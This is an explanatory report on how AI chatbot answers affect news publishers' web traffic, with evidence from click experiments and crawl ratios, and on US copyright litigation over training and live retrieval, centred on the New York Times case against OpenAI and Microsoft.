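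Most of these results also concern old products. The EBU tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT running GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as ChatGPT's default by the time the report came out in October 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also released newer models than the ones Suzgun and colleagues tested. The EBU was still quoting its 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). A newer project, the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026), examines which sources ten AI systems show to people in Hungary, not whether those sources deserve the credit.

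*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) examines which search results two more recent models, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and 5.5 Instant, link to. With version 5.3, 52% of the news pages received a citation in at least one run, the highest share for any type of source. With version 5.5, academic pages had the highest share, at 49%. Higher-ranked pages were somewhat more likely to get a link, and this advantage was larger in the newer model. Publication date made no clear difference in either model, so being new may not help an exclusive get a link if it ranks below its rewrites.

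## What chatbot answers do to publishers' traffic

For about two decades, publishers let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent visitors back. A crawler downloaded the Harbour Courier's article, and the search engine kept a copy in its index. A person searching for news about lead in the city's water saw a headline, a line or two of text and a link, and had to click the link to read the story.

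An answer on the results page relies on the same copying but removes much of the reason to click. The Daily News publishers allege an extreme case in their *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026), in which Microsoft's Copilot displayed a whole Chicago Tribune article one day after it went online, without the prominent link that a Bing search result has. Most answers copy far less, but even a short paraphrase with a link can lose the publisher a visit if it tells readers all they wanted to know.

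### Crawl-to-referral ratios

One common measure of this exchange is the crawl-to-referral ratio:

Crawl-to-referral ratio = pages a company's crawlers fetch ÷ visitors the company sends back

In their September 2026 brief, the publishers in the New York case cite figures from the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites and sells tools for controlling crawlers. Google fetched two pages for every visitor it sent in 2015 and 18 by June 2025, when OpenAI fetched 1,500, as PPC Land reports. If a crawler fetched 90,000 pages from the Courier's site, the Courier would get 45,000 visitors at Google's 2015 ratio, 5,000 at Google's 2025 ratio, and 60 at OpenAI's.

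The ratio doesn't show whether a publisher has lost any visitors. Google's ratio would have risen ninefold if Google had crawled the same amount and sent a ninth as many visitors, or if it had crawled nine times as much and sent the same number. The drop in visitors would severely harm publishers, while the extra crawling would mainly use up server capacity.

Crawling also serves different purposes. Fetching a page to train a model brings the publisher no visitors, so a company collecting training data can have a very high ratio even if its search tool sends readers to publishers. A chatbot company could also fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, so the ratio would make the exchange look better for publishers than it is. Some visits from apps also go uncounted, because apps often don't tell a website where the visitor came from.

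The figures vary a lot. Cloudflare's data put OpenAI's ratio of pages taken to visitors sent at 1,091 in mid-2025, and a dashboard Cloudflare opened in July 2026 recorded ratios from 118 to nearly 50,000. These figures are good evidence that AI companies take many more pages per visitor than Google did in 2015, but they don't measure how many visits publishers have lost because of AI answers.

### An experiment with Google's AI Overviews

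Measuring lost visits requires comparing similar searches with and without an AI answer. Agarwal and Sen made this comparison in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only active internet users who browsed with Chrome and searched mainly with Google.

The 1,065 participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension randomly assigned them to three groups. The control group of 396 people used Google as normal. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search tool. Over 95% of people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

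PPC Land gives the results from the June 2026 revision of the paper, for searches that triggered an overview:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, not counting advertisements | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |

Overviews cut clicks by 39.8% (an April draft put the figure at 38%). When a search did not trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the overviews caused the difference. People shown overviews did not search more often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks.

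The 39.8% figure applies only to searches with an overview, which were about 41% of the total. Across all searches, the April draft reports an average of 0.64 clicks with overviews hidden and 0.52 in the control group, which is about 19% lower.

Google has argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no sign of this. The two groups spent about the same amount of time on the pages they visited and were about equally likely to leave immediately. Both groups also rated Google's search equally highly.

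Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where people made 0.32 clicks per search with the overview and 0.60 without it. Overviews further down made no difference. But Google decides where an overview goes, so those lower on the page may have answered different kinds of questions.

Random assignment is important here because clicks have also been falling for other reasons. The marketing firm Seer Interactive found that click rates on searches with overviews fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025. But it also found that click rates on searches without overviews fell by 41% in a year, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Simply comparing click rates over time would therefore overstate the losses caused by overviews.

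The experiment covered only desktop computers, and people who take surveys for money may not search like everyone else. Two weeks is too short to show whether people's habits change. The sample was smaller than the 1,500 or so planned in the study's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, although the main effect was large enough to detect clearly.

For news publishers, the study's main limitation is that it counted clicks to all kinds of websites. Overviews are comparatively rare on news searches, as Google often tells publishers. The effect was clear only for searches seeking information, with no statistically significant change when people were looking for a particular website or trying to buy or do something. So Overviews may keep a reader who asks Google whether the city's school water is safe from reaching the Harbour Courier, though probably not one who searches for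 the paper by name.

The results from AI Mode suggest that conversational search could reduce clicks further. People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group. But many dropped out or bypassed the tool, so those who stayed were no longer a random sample.

News sites' total traffic has also fallen, in some cases by more than overviews alone are likely to explain. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) cites estimates from the data firm Similarweb that traffic fell by about 30% in a year at CNN and 40% at Business Insider and HuffPost. If a site got half its visits from Google, a 19% cut in those visits would lower its total by less than 10%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of premium publishers that found a smaller fall, with referrals from Google down by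 a median of 10% on the previous year over eight weeks in mid-2025.

### How often readers click a citation

Few readers click the source links in AI answers, though AI companies often point out that the links are there. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on just 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. These figures match those the Pew Research Center published in 2025, from almost 70,000 searches by 900 American adults, so both probably come from the same data. Google called Pew's methodology flawed and its set of searches skewed.

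Agarwal and Sen's experiment had a similar result. Links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that is 8% of the clicks on pages with an overview, it comes to about three clicks per hundred searches.

Suppose 10,000 people see an overview that cites the Courier and four other sites. At Pew's rate, about 100 would click any of the five links, and the Courier might get 20 visitors. Better attribution would therefore add little to its traffic unless it made people much more likely to click.

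Evidence on other AI search tools is weaker. The Times's lawsuit against Perplexity cites an estimate that AI search engines send news sites and blogs roughly 96% less referral traffic, according to Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*. The estimate comes from TollBit, which sells content licensing and so benefits if publishers decide they can't rely on referrals.

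### OpenAI's evidence on the suing publishers

OpenAI told the court in September 2026 that ChatGPT had not reduced traffic to the publishers suing it. Its expert, the economist Avi Goldfarb, used data on individuals to examine how starting to use ChatGPT affected their visits to the publishers' websites, and found no impact. He had too little of this data for The Intercept or the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he looked at their overall web traffic and again found no impact.

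OpenAI says this is unsurprising because the articles in dispute are mostly old. Over 95% of the Times's articles predate November 2015, and two-thirds predate 1981. Someone who learns about the 1951 baseball season from ChatGPT is unlikely to skip today's Times as a result. This argument is reasonable for answers from the model's memory but much weaker for Browse, which looks up current pages.

The publishers' experts criticise Goldfarb's analysis, but OpenAI says they have offered no data analysis of their own showing that ChatGPT reduced traffic. The publishers reply that OpenAI has the burden of proving that it did no harm. The two sides also dispute which losses count in law. The publishers also cite Microsoft's internal records, in which users clicked through to websites belonging to the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search.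 The public version of the brief blacks out the figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the differences were.

Microsoft's records are useful because they concern the suing publishers' own sites and come from a defendant. But people may ask Copilot different questions from those they type into Bing, including some they would never have searched for, so a lower click rate doesn't prove that the publishers lost visits. According to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026), Microsoft maintains that there is "no evidence of market substitution".

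### How both findings can be right

Agarwal and Sen's experiment measured how clicks on a Google results page change when an AI answer appears above the links, whether or not the user wanted one. Goldfarb measured how visits to particular news sites change after people choose to use ChatGPT. If Google's overviews reduced news reading equally among people who use ChatGPT and people who do not, comparing the two groups would not reveal the loss.

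Padilla, Lam, Lambrecht and Hollenbeck studied the desktop browsing of a panel of more than a million Americans in 2022 and 2023, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They identified 2,041 people who had begun using ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Bard regularly and compared them with people who had not yet started. The new users searched the web as much as before for about five months. Their searches then began to fall, eventually by 21.7%. Questions beginning with words such as "how" or "why" fell sharply, but searches for a particular website held steady.

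The losses also depended on the size of the site. Padilla and colleagues found no significant decline in traffic to the 500 largest websites, but the new users' traffic to the smallest sites fell by 41.8%. There were about 4.5 million of these small sites, and together they had a quarter of all traffic.

Goldfarb's result for the Times is consistent with this, since many people go to a well-known newspaper directly or search for it by name. In April 2025, unpaid search results supplied 36.5% of the Times's traffic. If a ChatGPT user made 21.7% fewer searches and their search visits to the Times fell in proportion, their total visits would fall by about 8%. The real fall would probably be smaller, because people would still search for the Times by name. People's news reading varies so much from week to week that a study could easily miss an effect of this size, and OpenAI's summary of Goldfarb's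 result gives no margin of error.

A study's timing could also affect its findings. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 without web access, so it couldn't answer questions about the day's news. We would therefore learn little about chatbots that search the web from data covering its first months. A study that stopped soon after people started using a chatbot might also miss the delayed fall that Padilla and colleagues found. Their own study is limited too, because it ended in 2023. Its participants also chose to use chatbots, so other changes in their lives may have affected their browsing.

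### Visits, revenue and small outlets

None of these studies measured how much money publishers lost, and the value of a visit varies widely. If the Courier earns $20 in advertising per thousand visits, losing 10,000 visits would cost it $200. If one in 500 of those visitors would also have bought a $100 subscription, the loss would be $2,200. Agarwal and Sen stress that visits help publishers win subscribers and learn about their audience, so some of the damage may appear only later.

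The publishers' financial results do not settle the question either. The Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, and its digital advertising revenue rose by 20.7% in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI describes the Times's business as "healthier than ever". Ziff Davis's revenue grew by 3.5% in 2025, but in August 2026 it wrote down the value of its health media business by $54.8 million as advertising revenue fell. A publisher can grow despite losing readers to chatbots, or shrink for unrelated reasons, so an economist estimating the damage would have to work out what each publisher would have earned without chatbots.

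Small outlets may have the most to lose, but there is little evidence about them. Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026), a suit by mostly independent newspaper companies, alleges that the AI boom will be "a death knell for local journalism" unless the courts hold OpenAI and Microsoft accountable. The 41.8% fall was measured, but across millions of small websites of every kind, so local newspapers may have done better or worse. Browsing panels also contain few visits to any one small site. Goldfarb had too little individual data to study The Intercept, which has a national audience, and there would probably be even less for a city newspaper like the Courier.

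## US copyright law on training models with news

A publisher that loses readers to a chatbot has to show that the company behind it infringed its copyright, because the loss alone is not grounds to sue. Training is usually the largest act of copying, since it takes in whole archives. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that training is fair use, and no US appeals court has decided that question for a chatbot. The answer depends largely on whether a judge should consider training alone, when no reader sees the copies, or together with the products it makes possible.

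### From the first complaint to the summary judgment motions

The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) describes months of talks in which the newspaper sought "fair value" for its work. The talks failed, and on December 27, 2023 the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging billions of dollars in damages (Bergen, 2023, *New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft for training their AI*). OpenAI says it negotiated in good faith and learned of the suit by reading the Times.

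The Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting sued in 2024. The court had merged their cases with the Times's by January 2025, when OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to dismiss the claims, according to OPB's *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) explains that in April Stein dismissed the unfair competition claims but let the main ones go ahead. These were the claims that the companies had copied articles themselves (direct infringement) and had helped others to infringe (contributory infringement). Ziff Davis sued later that month.

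The case has since narrowed. In June 2026 the publishers asked to drop some contributory infringement claims and rewrite others because of a recent Supreme Court ruling (Mealey's, *News Plaintiffs Ask To Amend Contributory Copyright Claims Against Microsoft*, 2026). Stein dismissed more claims in August, but direct infringement is still the core of the case.

On September 4, 2026, the publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft all asked for summary judgment. The same day, the book authors filed their own motion, which also accuses the companies of pirating books, according to the Authors Guild (2026). Three days earlier, the U.S. Department of Justice had backed OpenAI in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). In October, the publishers withdrew a study they had cited, after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded it without saying so. Stein had not ruled by early December.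 Axios reported that any trial could take place in 2027.

### What the publishers say the companies copied

The publishers want Stein to hold the companies liable for copying at five stages. PPC Land lists four: acquiring the articles, training on them, fetching them to answer a question (grounding), and reproducing them in outputs. The fifth is redacted in the public version of the publishers' brief.

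Separating the stages helps the publishers, because a company needs a defence for each one. If Stein found training fair, the publishers could still win on how OpenAI obtained the articles. Most came from web pages, including pages in the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation. But OpenAI also obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research dataset of more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, whose licence allowed only non-commercial language research, education and technology development. OpenAI cannot easily describe that dataset as text anyone could read on the open web.

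The publishers' experts say that OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in the case. OpenAI argues that there is no evidence that it copied the other 4.5 million or so.

The number of works matters because US law sets damages per work, normally at least $750 each. The minimum for 6.3 million articles would be about $4.7 billion. The statute treats a compilation as a single work, so the publishers have asked Stein to rule that each article counts separately. If he counted each newspaper issue as one work and issues averaged 100 articles, the minimum would fall to about $47 million.

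### Proving that an article was copied

There are millions of articles, too many to check by eye, so the publishers' experts measure how much wording each one shares with the text in the companies' files. They first remove quoted material and non-letter characters. The Times and the Daily News group seek judgment only on articles that share both at least 80% of their three-word sequences and a run of 16 words with the companies' copy.

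Suppose the Harbour Courier wrote, "City officials hid the lead tests from parents for months." The sentence has ten words, so it contains eight three-word sequences, starting with "City officials hid". If the copy replaces "lead" with "water", three sequences no longer match: "hid the lead", "the lead tests" and "lead tests from". The other five still match, so the score is 5/8, or 62.5%, and the sentence fails.

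For a text of n words with k single-word changes, spaced well apart, the score is:

Score = 1 − 3k/(n − 2)

An 800-word article could have 53 such changes and still score just over 80%. If the changes were evenly spaced, the longest unbroken run would be about 14 words, and the article would fail the second test. Real edits tend to cluster, so most lightly edited articles would pass both tests. The second test presumably requires a 16-word run because a very long document may contain many of a short article's three-word phrases by coincidence.

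Ziff Davis compares single words instead. It treats two texts as an exact match if at least 95% of the words in one appear in the other. A revised version needs only 80%, but its Jaccard similarity must also be above 50%:

Jaccard similarity = different words that appear in both texts ÷ different words that appear in either

If an article with 300 different words shared 240 of them with a page that had 3,000, 80% of the article's words would match, but the Jaccard similarity would be only about 8%.

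These tests are fairly cautious. The Daily Ledger's rewrite of the Courier's story would not meet them, which is the right result because the rewrite took only facts. A copy of only the first half of a Courier article would not meet them either, although copying half an article can infringe. The publishers would leave everything below the thresholds to a jury.

### The earlier rulings

The ruling with the most authority over Judge Stein is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), known as Google Books, because it comes from the Second Circuit, the appeals court above him. Google had scanned whole books without permission so that people could search them and see short snippets. The court held that this was fair use, largely because people could use the search tool to learn about the books but not as a substitute for reading them.

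Two federal judges in California ruled on training language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use and called it "transformative—spectacularly so". Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but mainly because the authors had offered little evidence of harm. Neither decision binds Stein. The Times argues that both cases differ from its own because those authors did not show that the models' outputs competed with their books.

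Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes a September 2026 decision by the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions. They based questions on thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of legal points written by its editors. The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, and the appeals court agreed that the copying was not fair use.

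In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS used Westlaw's headnotes for a purpose much like Westlaw's own, advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and won over some of its customers. But the judge also noted that ROSS's software was not generative AI, because it only returned passages from existing court opinions. This distinction matters because the main argument for training chatbots is that they create new text.

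The trial judge had made the same distinction in 2025 between AI that generates text and AI that doesn't. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called the distinction "murky" because courts had allowed copying for other tools that don't generate text, such as plagiarism detectors.

The ROSS ruling may help the news publishers more than this distinction suggests. ROSS's users saw court opinions, which are not copyrighted, but not the headnotes ROSS had copied for training. A company can therefore lose even if its product never displays the text it copied, and OpenAI's defence relies heavily on how little text ChatGPT displays. OpenAI can reply that ROSS sold a single product that competed with Westlaw, whereas people use ChatGPT for many purposes, from recipes to programming.

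The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, responded to the ruling with *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court did "a disservice to fair use".

### The purpose of the copying

The first fair use factor is whether the copying serves a new purpose. OpenAI says that journalists write to engage readers, while it copied articles to extract patterns of language and facts about the world. The resulting model can translate a letter or write computer code, which no newspaper archive can do. OpenAI also points out that the publishers use its models. OpenAI makes money from the models, but under Google Books, commercial motives count for less when a use is highly transformative.

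The publishers deny that the training was transformative. They say the companies copied journalism to build commercial products that answer the questions readers used to bring to news sites. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling gives them some support. The Andy Warhol Foundation had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine, and the Court held that this use served much the same purpose as the photograph Warhol had worked from, despite his new style. A chatbot that reports yesterday's local news also serves much the same purpose as a newspaper.

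OpenAI probably has the stronger argument on this factor when only training is at issue. The publishers' argument is stronger for answers drawn from live web pages, where the model uses a particular article to answer a question about the news.

### Facts, style and whole articles

The second factor, the nature of the work, also favours OpenAI. The articles are published and mostly factual, and some have little or no protectable expression. OpenAI's examples include sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals.

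Such examples are little help in judging the Courier's investigation, which involved many choices of wording and structure. The publishers could also argue that a language model learns from wording as well as facts, and that OpenAI could have used a table if it had wanted only the snow totals. But courts seldom give this factor much weight, and the U.S. Department of Justice expects neither it nor the third factor to play a major role.

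The third fair use factor is the amount copied. The publishers point out that the companies took entire articles, and Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers accuse the companies of wanting a world in which they can do so freely. OpenAI replies that Google copied entire books and won, because this factor depends on how much the public can see. Alsup and Chhabria both accepted that training required whole books.

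OpenAI adds that experts in Google Books extracted 16% of a book, whereas the publishers' experts extracted under 4.4% on average from the articles that yielded anything. The comparison is of limited help because 4.4% of an 800-word article is about 35 words, which could be the opening sentence that sums up the story.

### Harm to the market

On the fourth factor, harm to the market, OpenAI's main legal argument relies on Google Books. In that case, the Second Circuit accepted that an author might lose a sale because a snippet gave someone the historical fact they were looking for, but held that such a loss doesn't count because copyright doesn't protect facts. On that reasoning, the Courier would have no claim over a reader who learned about the lead tests from ChatGPT and never visited its site. OpenAI also relies on its economist's finding that ChatGPT did not reduce visits to the publishers'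 sites.

The publishers can insist that OpenAI has the burden of proof, and they can also try to distinguish Google Books on its facts. Google turned snippets off for books such as dictionaries and cookbooks, where a single snippet might be all a reader wanted. A short news report is arguably closer to a dictionary entry than to a history book.

Lost licence fees may be a better argument for publishers, because OpenAI and other AI developers already pay for some news. In 1994 the Second Circuit ruled against the oil company Texaco for photocopying journal articles for its researchers, partly because publishers had a workable system for selling permission. AI companies call this reasoning circular, since a publisher can lose a fee only if the law required one. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected claims for lost training fees, but Stein has to follow the Texaco ruling, and the existing deals are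 evidence of a real market for licensing news.

The government interprets the deals differently, noting that publishers can sell access to live and paywalled material whether or not training is fair use. An AI company that signs a licence might therefore be paying for access rather than for permission to train, so the terms of each deal matter.

### Market dilution and machine-written local news

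The publishers' most ambitious theory is market dilution, which holds that large numbers of machine-written substitutes can harm the market for a work even when none of them copies it. Chhabria set out the theory in *Kadrey*, although he acknowledged that it had never made a difference in a case. He wrote that AI developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders" because their models could otherwise destroy the incentive to write. The publishers quote his suggestion that news may be more vulnerable to market dilution than other kinds of writing.

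Their first evidence is the difference in cost. They calculate that a million machine-written articles would cost $6,800, which is consistent with a price of roughly $10 per million tokens if each 500-word article is about 670 tokens long. The Times spends close to $2 billion a year on about half a million works, or some $4,000 each.

However, the Times's figure includes the cost of reporting as well as writing. A ruling based on the whole difference in cost would partly protect the investigation itself, which the Supreme Court refused to do in *Feist*.

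The publishers also point to "pink slime" sites, which pose as local newspapers. Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For ‘Pink Slime’* (2025) reports that they asked the court to make OpenAI show how its models help such sites. The publishers accuse the sites of diverting readers and revenue. A fake local paper could take advertising from the Courier, but the publishers also need to connect that loss to the copying of their articles, and a model trained without the Times's archive might write pink slime almost as well.

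The publishers have a partial answer, because the Supreme Court has told judges to consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. Judge Stein could therefore consider the effect of every developer copying every newspaper. A model trained on no professional journalism might write much less convincing news, though an expert would have to show this by experiment.

The government attacks the theory more directly, arguing that training is a separate use that shows nothing to the public and that Chhabria wrongly merged it with what users later do with the model. It also says that an output can cause the relevant kind of market harm only if it is substantially similar to the original. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The government says that, by Chhabria's logic, she would have owed him damages whenever she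 published something.

Chhabria had already rejected a similar comparison, in which Alsup likened training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. A writer who learns from Hemingway produces one writer's books, while a model lets anyone generate countless competing works. That difference in scale is real, but it may not be enough to establish market harm in New York. Google Books ties market harm to a work's protected expression, so Stein would have to stretch or distinguish it to accept dilution. The US Copyright Office appeared to endorse a similar theory in May 2025, but the government says the Office's view deserves no deference.

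### The government's statement and the other briefs

This seems to be the first time the US government has taken a position in an AI training case, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The government's view is only advisory, and part of it concerns policy, including national security and competition with countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property. The government also warns that licence fees would leave training to the largest technology companies and act as a subsidy for "old mainstream media companies". The concern about competition is reasonable, but OpenAI is not one of the small companies that the argument is meant to protect.

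The statement is also narrower than some of its language suggests. It covers training but leaves open whether particular outputs infringe and whether a licensing system would be practical.

On October 30 OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs that support fair use, including the government's. According to Rijo, the other filers include library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Khosla Ventures and several law professors. Two of the professors are Sag and Brian Frye, the critic of plagiarism rules. OpenAI chose the excerpts, and its post mentions no brief in support of the publishers.

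The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief for neither side. It considers it probably fair to train the models behind ChatGPT, but not for ChatGPT to fetch web pages and reproduce them in its answers. Wikimedia's situation is unusual because its own pages are a major source for chatbots, and anyone can reuse them for free under certain conditions.

### What the Anthropic settlement settled

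Alsup also held in *Bartz* that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's downloading millions of books from pirate websites and keeping them in a permanent library, whatever the company later did with them. Facing a trial over damages, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books.

The settlement resolved past claims over those books, but it did not give Anthropic a licence for future training or cover claims about its models' output. Settlements set no precedent, and this one ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training. Publishers who cite the $1.5 billion as the price of training data read too much into it, because the only claims still heading for trial concerned piracy.

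Its relevance to news depends on how OpenAI obtained the articles. Copying a page that a newspaper shows to everyone is different from downloading a pirated book. The publishers have a stronger case over the Annotated Corpus, if they can show that OpenAI broke the corpus's licence, and perhaps over paywalled articles. PPC Land notes that Common Crawl's software captures some paywalled articles because it never runs the code that checks for a subscription.

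### What the judge can decide without a trial

A judge can grant summary judgment only if the two sides have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. Fair use questions often suit this procedure. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that judges make the final decision on fair use, although a jury may first have to settle disputed facts.

| Question | Can Stein decide it without a trial? |
|---|---|
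| Did the companies copy the articles that pass the matching tests? | Yes, unless they raise real doubt about the matches |
| Is training on those articles fair use? | Yes, if the remaining disagreement is about law |
| Did ChatGPT harm the market for the articles? | Only if one side has too little evidence, or if the alleged harm does not count in law |
| Do damages run per article or per newspaper issue? | Yes, if the facts about how the articles appeared are clear |
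| Did the companies copy articles that fall below the thresholds? | The publishers propose leaving this to a jury |
| How much should the companies pay, and did they infringe wilfully? | Usually a matter for a jury |

All three motions could fail in part. Market harm is the most likely reason, because the economists disagree and much of the evidence is still secret. But Stein could avoid that dispute by ruling, as OpenAI asks, that the loss of readers who only wanted facts does not count as market harm. He could also follow Alsup in treating each stage separately, and find that the training was fair use but the way OpenAI acquired some of the articles was not. The losing side would almost certainly appeal to the Second Circuit, which would have to decide how far its ruling on Google's book scans applies to chatbots.

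## US copyright law on answers drawn from live news pages

A ruling that training is fair use would not settle whether a chatbot may copy a current news article to answer a question. A company trains a model on an article so that the model can do many things largely unrelated to the article. With retrieval, the software copies an article for a single answer, often about the events the article reports, so the user may see no need to visit the newspaper's site.

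In its statement supporting OpenAI, the Justice Department wants courts to assess fair use one use at a time, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The department proposed this to protect training from complaints about outputs, but under the same rule, a company that wins on training still has to defend retrieval.

### OpenAI's defence of Browse

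OpenAI argues that when ChatGPT uses Browse, its web search function, the model reads pages for their facts and answers in its own words. PPC Land reports that the company's brief includes a real conversation from September 26, 2024, in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene would make landfall. Copyright doesn't protect that fact, but ChatGPT may have to copy a protected page to find it, and OpenAI has to explain why that copy is lawful.

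OpenAI relies on cases about copies that the public never saw. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a game company copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, and the court found fair use even though the new games competed with Sega's. In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), another court said a company could copy a copyrighted database if it had no other way to extract the property data. Local tax assessors had collected that data, whereas the Harbour Courier spent months on its own investigation. That work makes the Courier more sympathetic, but under *Feist* the effort of gathering facts does not make them copyrightable.

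On the amount copied, OpenAI says that users never see the excerpts Browse takes. It says search snippets make up over 96% of the disputed copies, which also helps its case. However, we can't tell from a percentage how many pages ChatGPT opened. If the publishers had identified a million copies, almost 40,000 could still have come from the newspapers' own sites.

OpenAI makes the same argument from Google Books about market harm as it does for training. It argues that losing a reader who got an unprotected fact from an AI answer doesn't count as market harm, and that this would hold even if services like Browse became widespread. The argument is strong when an answer contains only facts, but weaker against a claim for lost licence fees.

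A 2018 Second Circuit ruling is a less favorable precedent for AI companies. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let business customers search them by keyword and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court accepted that the service had a somewhat new purpose but ruled for Fox News because customers could see almost all the Fox material they wanted while TVEyes paid Fox nothing. A chatbot answer that takes one fact from the Courier is closer to a Google Books snippet, while one that reproduces the Courier's first six paragraphs is closer to a TVEyes clip.

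### The publishers' case against Microsoft

The publishers have asked Judge Stein to rule that Microsoft infringed their copyright through retrieval, which they call grounding. They say he shouldn't decide the same question about OpenAI until he rules on their request to sanction the company over evidence. OpenAI has asked him to rule that Browse is lawful anyway.

The publishers' case starts with Microsoft's copying of articles to ground Copilot's answers. Microsoft needs a defence for that copying even when an answer quotes nothing. The publishers also claim that Copilot's answers replace visits to their sites, and Microsoft's records of lower click rates from Copilot give that claim some support.

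Copilot allegedly displayed a Chicago Tribune article in full. The Daily News group's *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* also describes an answer containing nearly the whole text of an April 2024 New York Daily News story about an eclipse that had delayed a Yankees game. A defence that depends on extracting facts would not cover either answer. But a few examples from 2024 can't show how often Copilot reproduced articles this way, or whether it still does.

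Microsoft replies that the publishers had "every ability to opt out of web grounding", according to MLex. This may be relevant to whether the publishers agreed to the copying, but it is a weaker argument for fair use, because under copyright law a person who wants to copy a work must normally ask first.

### Wikimedia's position

The Wikimedia Foundation's brief accepts training as likely fair use but not the reproduction of fetched pages, which is roughly where the publishers' claims are strongest. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the brief also argues that copying a page from a website shouldn't count as a copyright "use" at all. If Stein accepted all of this, the publishers would lose on how the companies acquired and trained on web articles, but could still win on retrieval.

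Wikimedia says neither side has looked closely at how retrieval disturbs "the flow of information between human authors and audiences". Rijo questions this, and OpenAI does devote about a third of its brief to Browse. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on November 6, 2026. Acceptance means only that he may consider them.

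People who reuse Wikipedia's text must credit it and keep the material under the same open licence. Credit is a condition of permission, so a chatbot that copied a passage without credit would need fair use to excuse it. Credit alone would not satisfy a newspaper that sells subscriptions. The Courier gives nobody a general licence to reprint its stories, even with credit.

The licence's conditions also apply only to uses that need permission under copyright law. If ChatGPT takes only a date from a Wikipedia article, it needs no permission, so the conditions don't apply.

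### When a summary infringes

A retrieval answer is usually a summary, and three rulings from the federal court in Manhattan in 2025 suggest where the line lies.

| Ruling | The outputs in dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Stein, April | Bullet-point summaries of news articles by the Center for Investigative Reporting | Claim dismissed |
| Judge Stein, October | Summaries of novels and outlines for sequels | Claim goes ahead |
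| Judge McMahon, November | Answers from Cohere's chatbot, some nearly identical to news articles | Claim goes ahead |

The bullet points in the April case shared only facts with the articles, and Stein dismissed the claim "with prejudice", so the publisher cannot rewrite its complaint and refile it.

In October, Stein let the novelists' claim proceed despite OpenAI's comparison with the news summaries. According to Loeb & Loeb, OpenAI had also complained that the novelists had not attached examples of the outputs. Stein looked at a ChatGPT summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and thought a reader could find it substantially similar to the book because it followed the plot, characters and themes.

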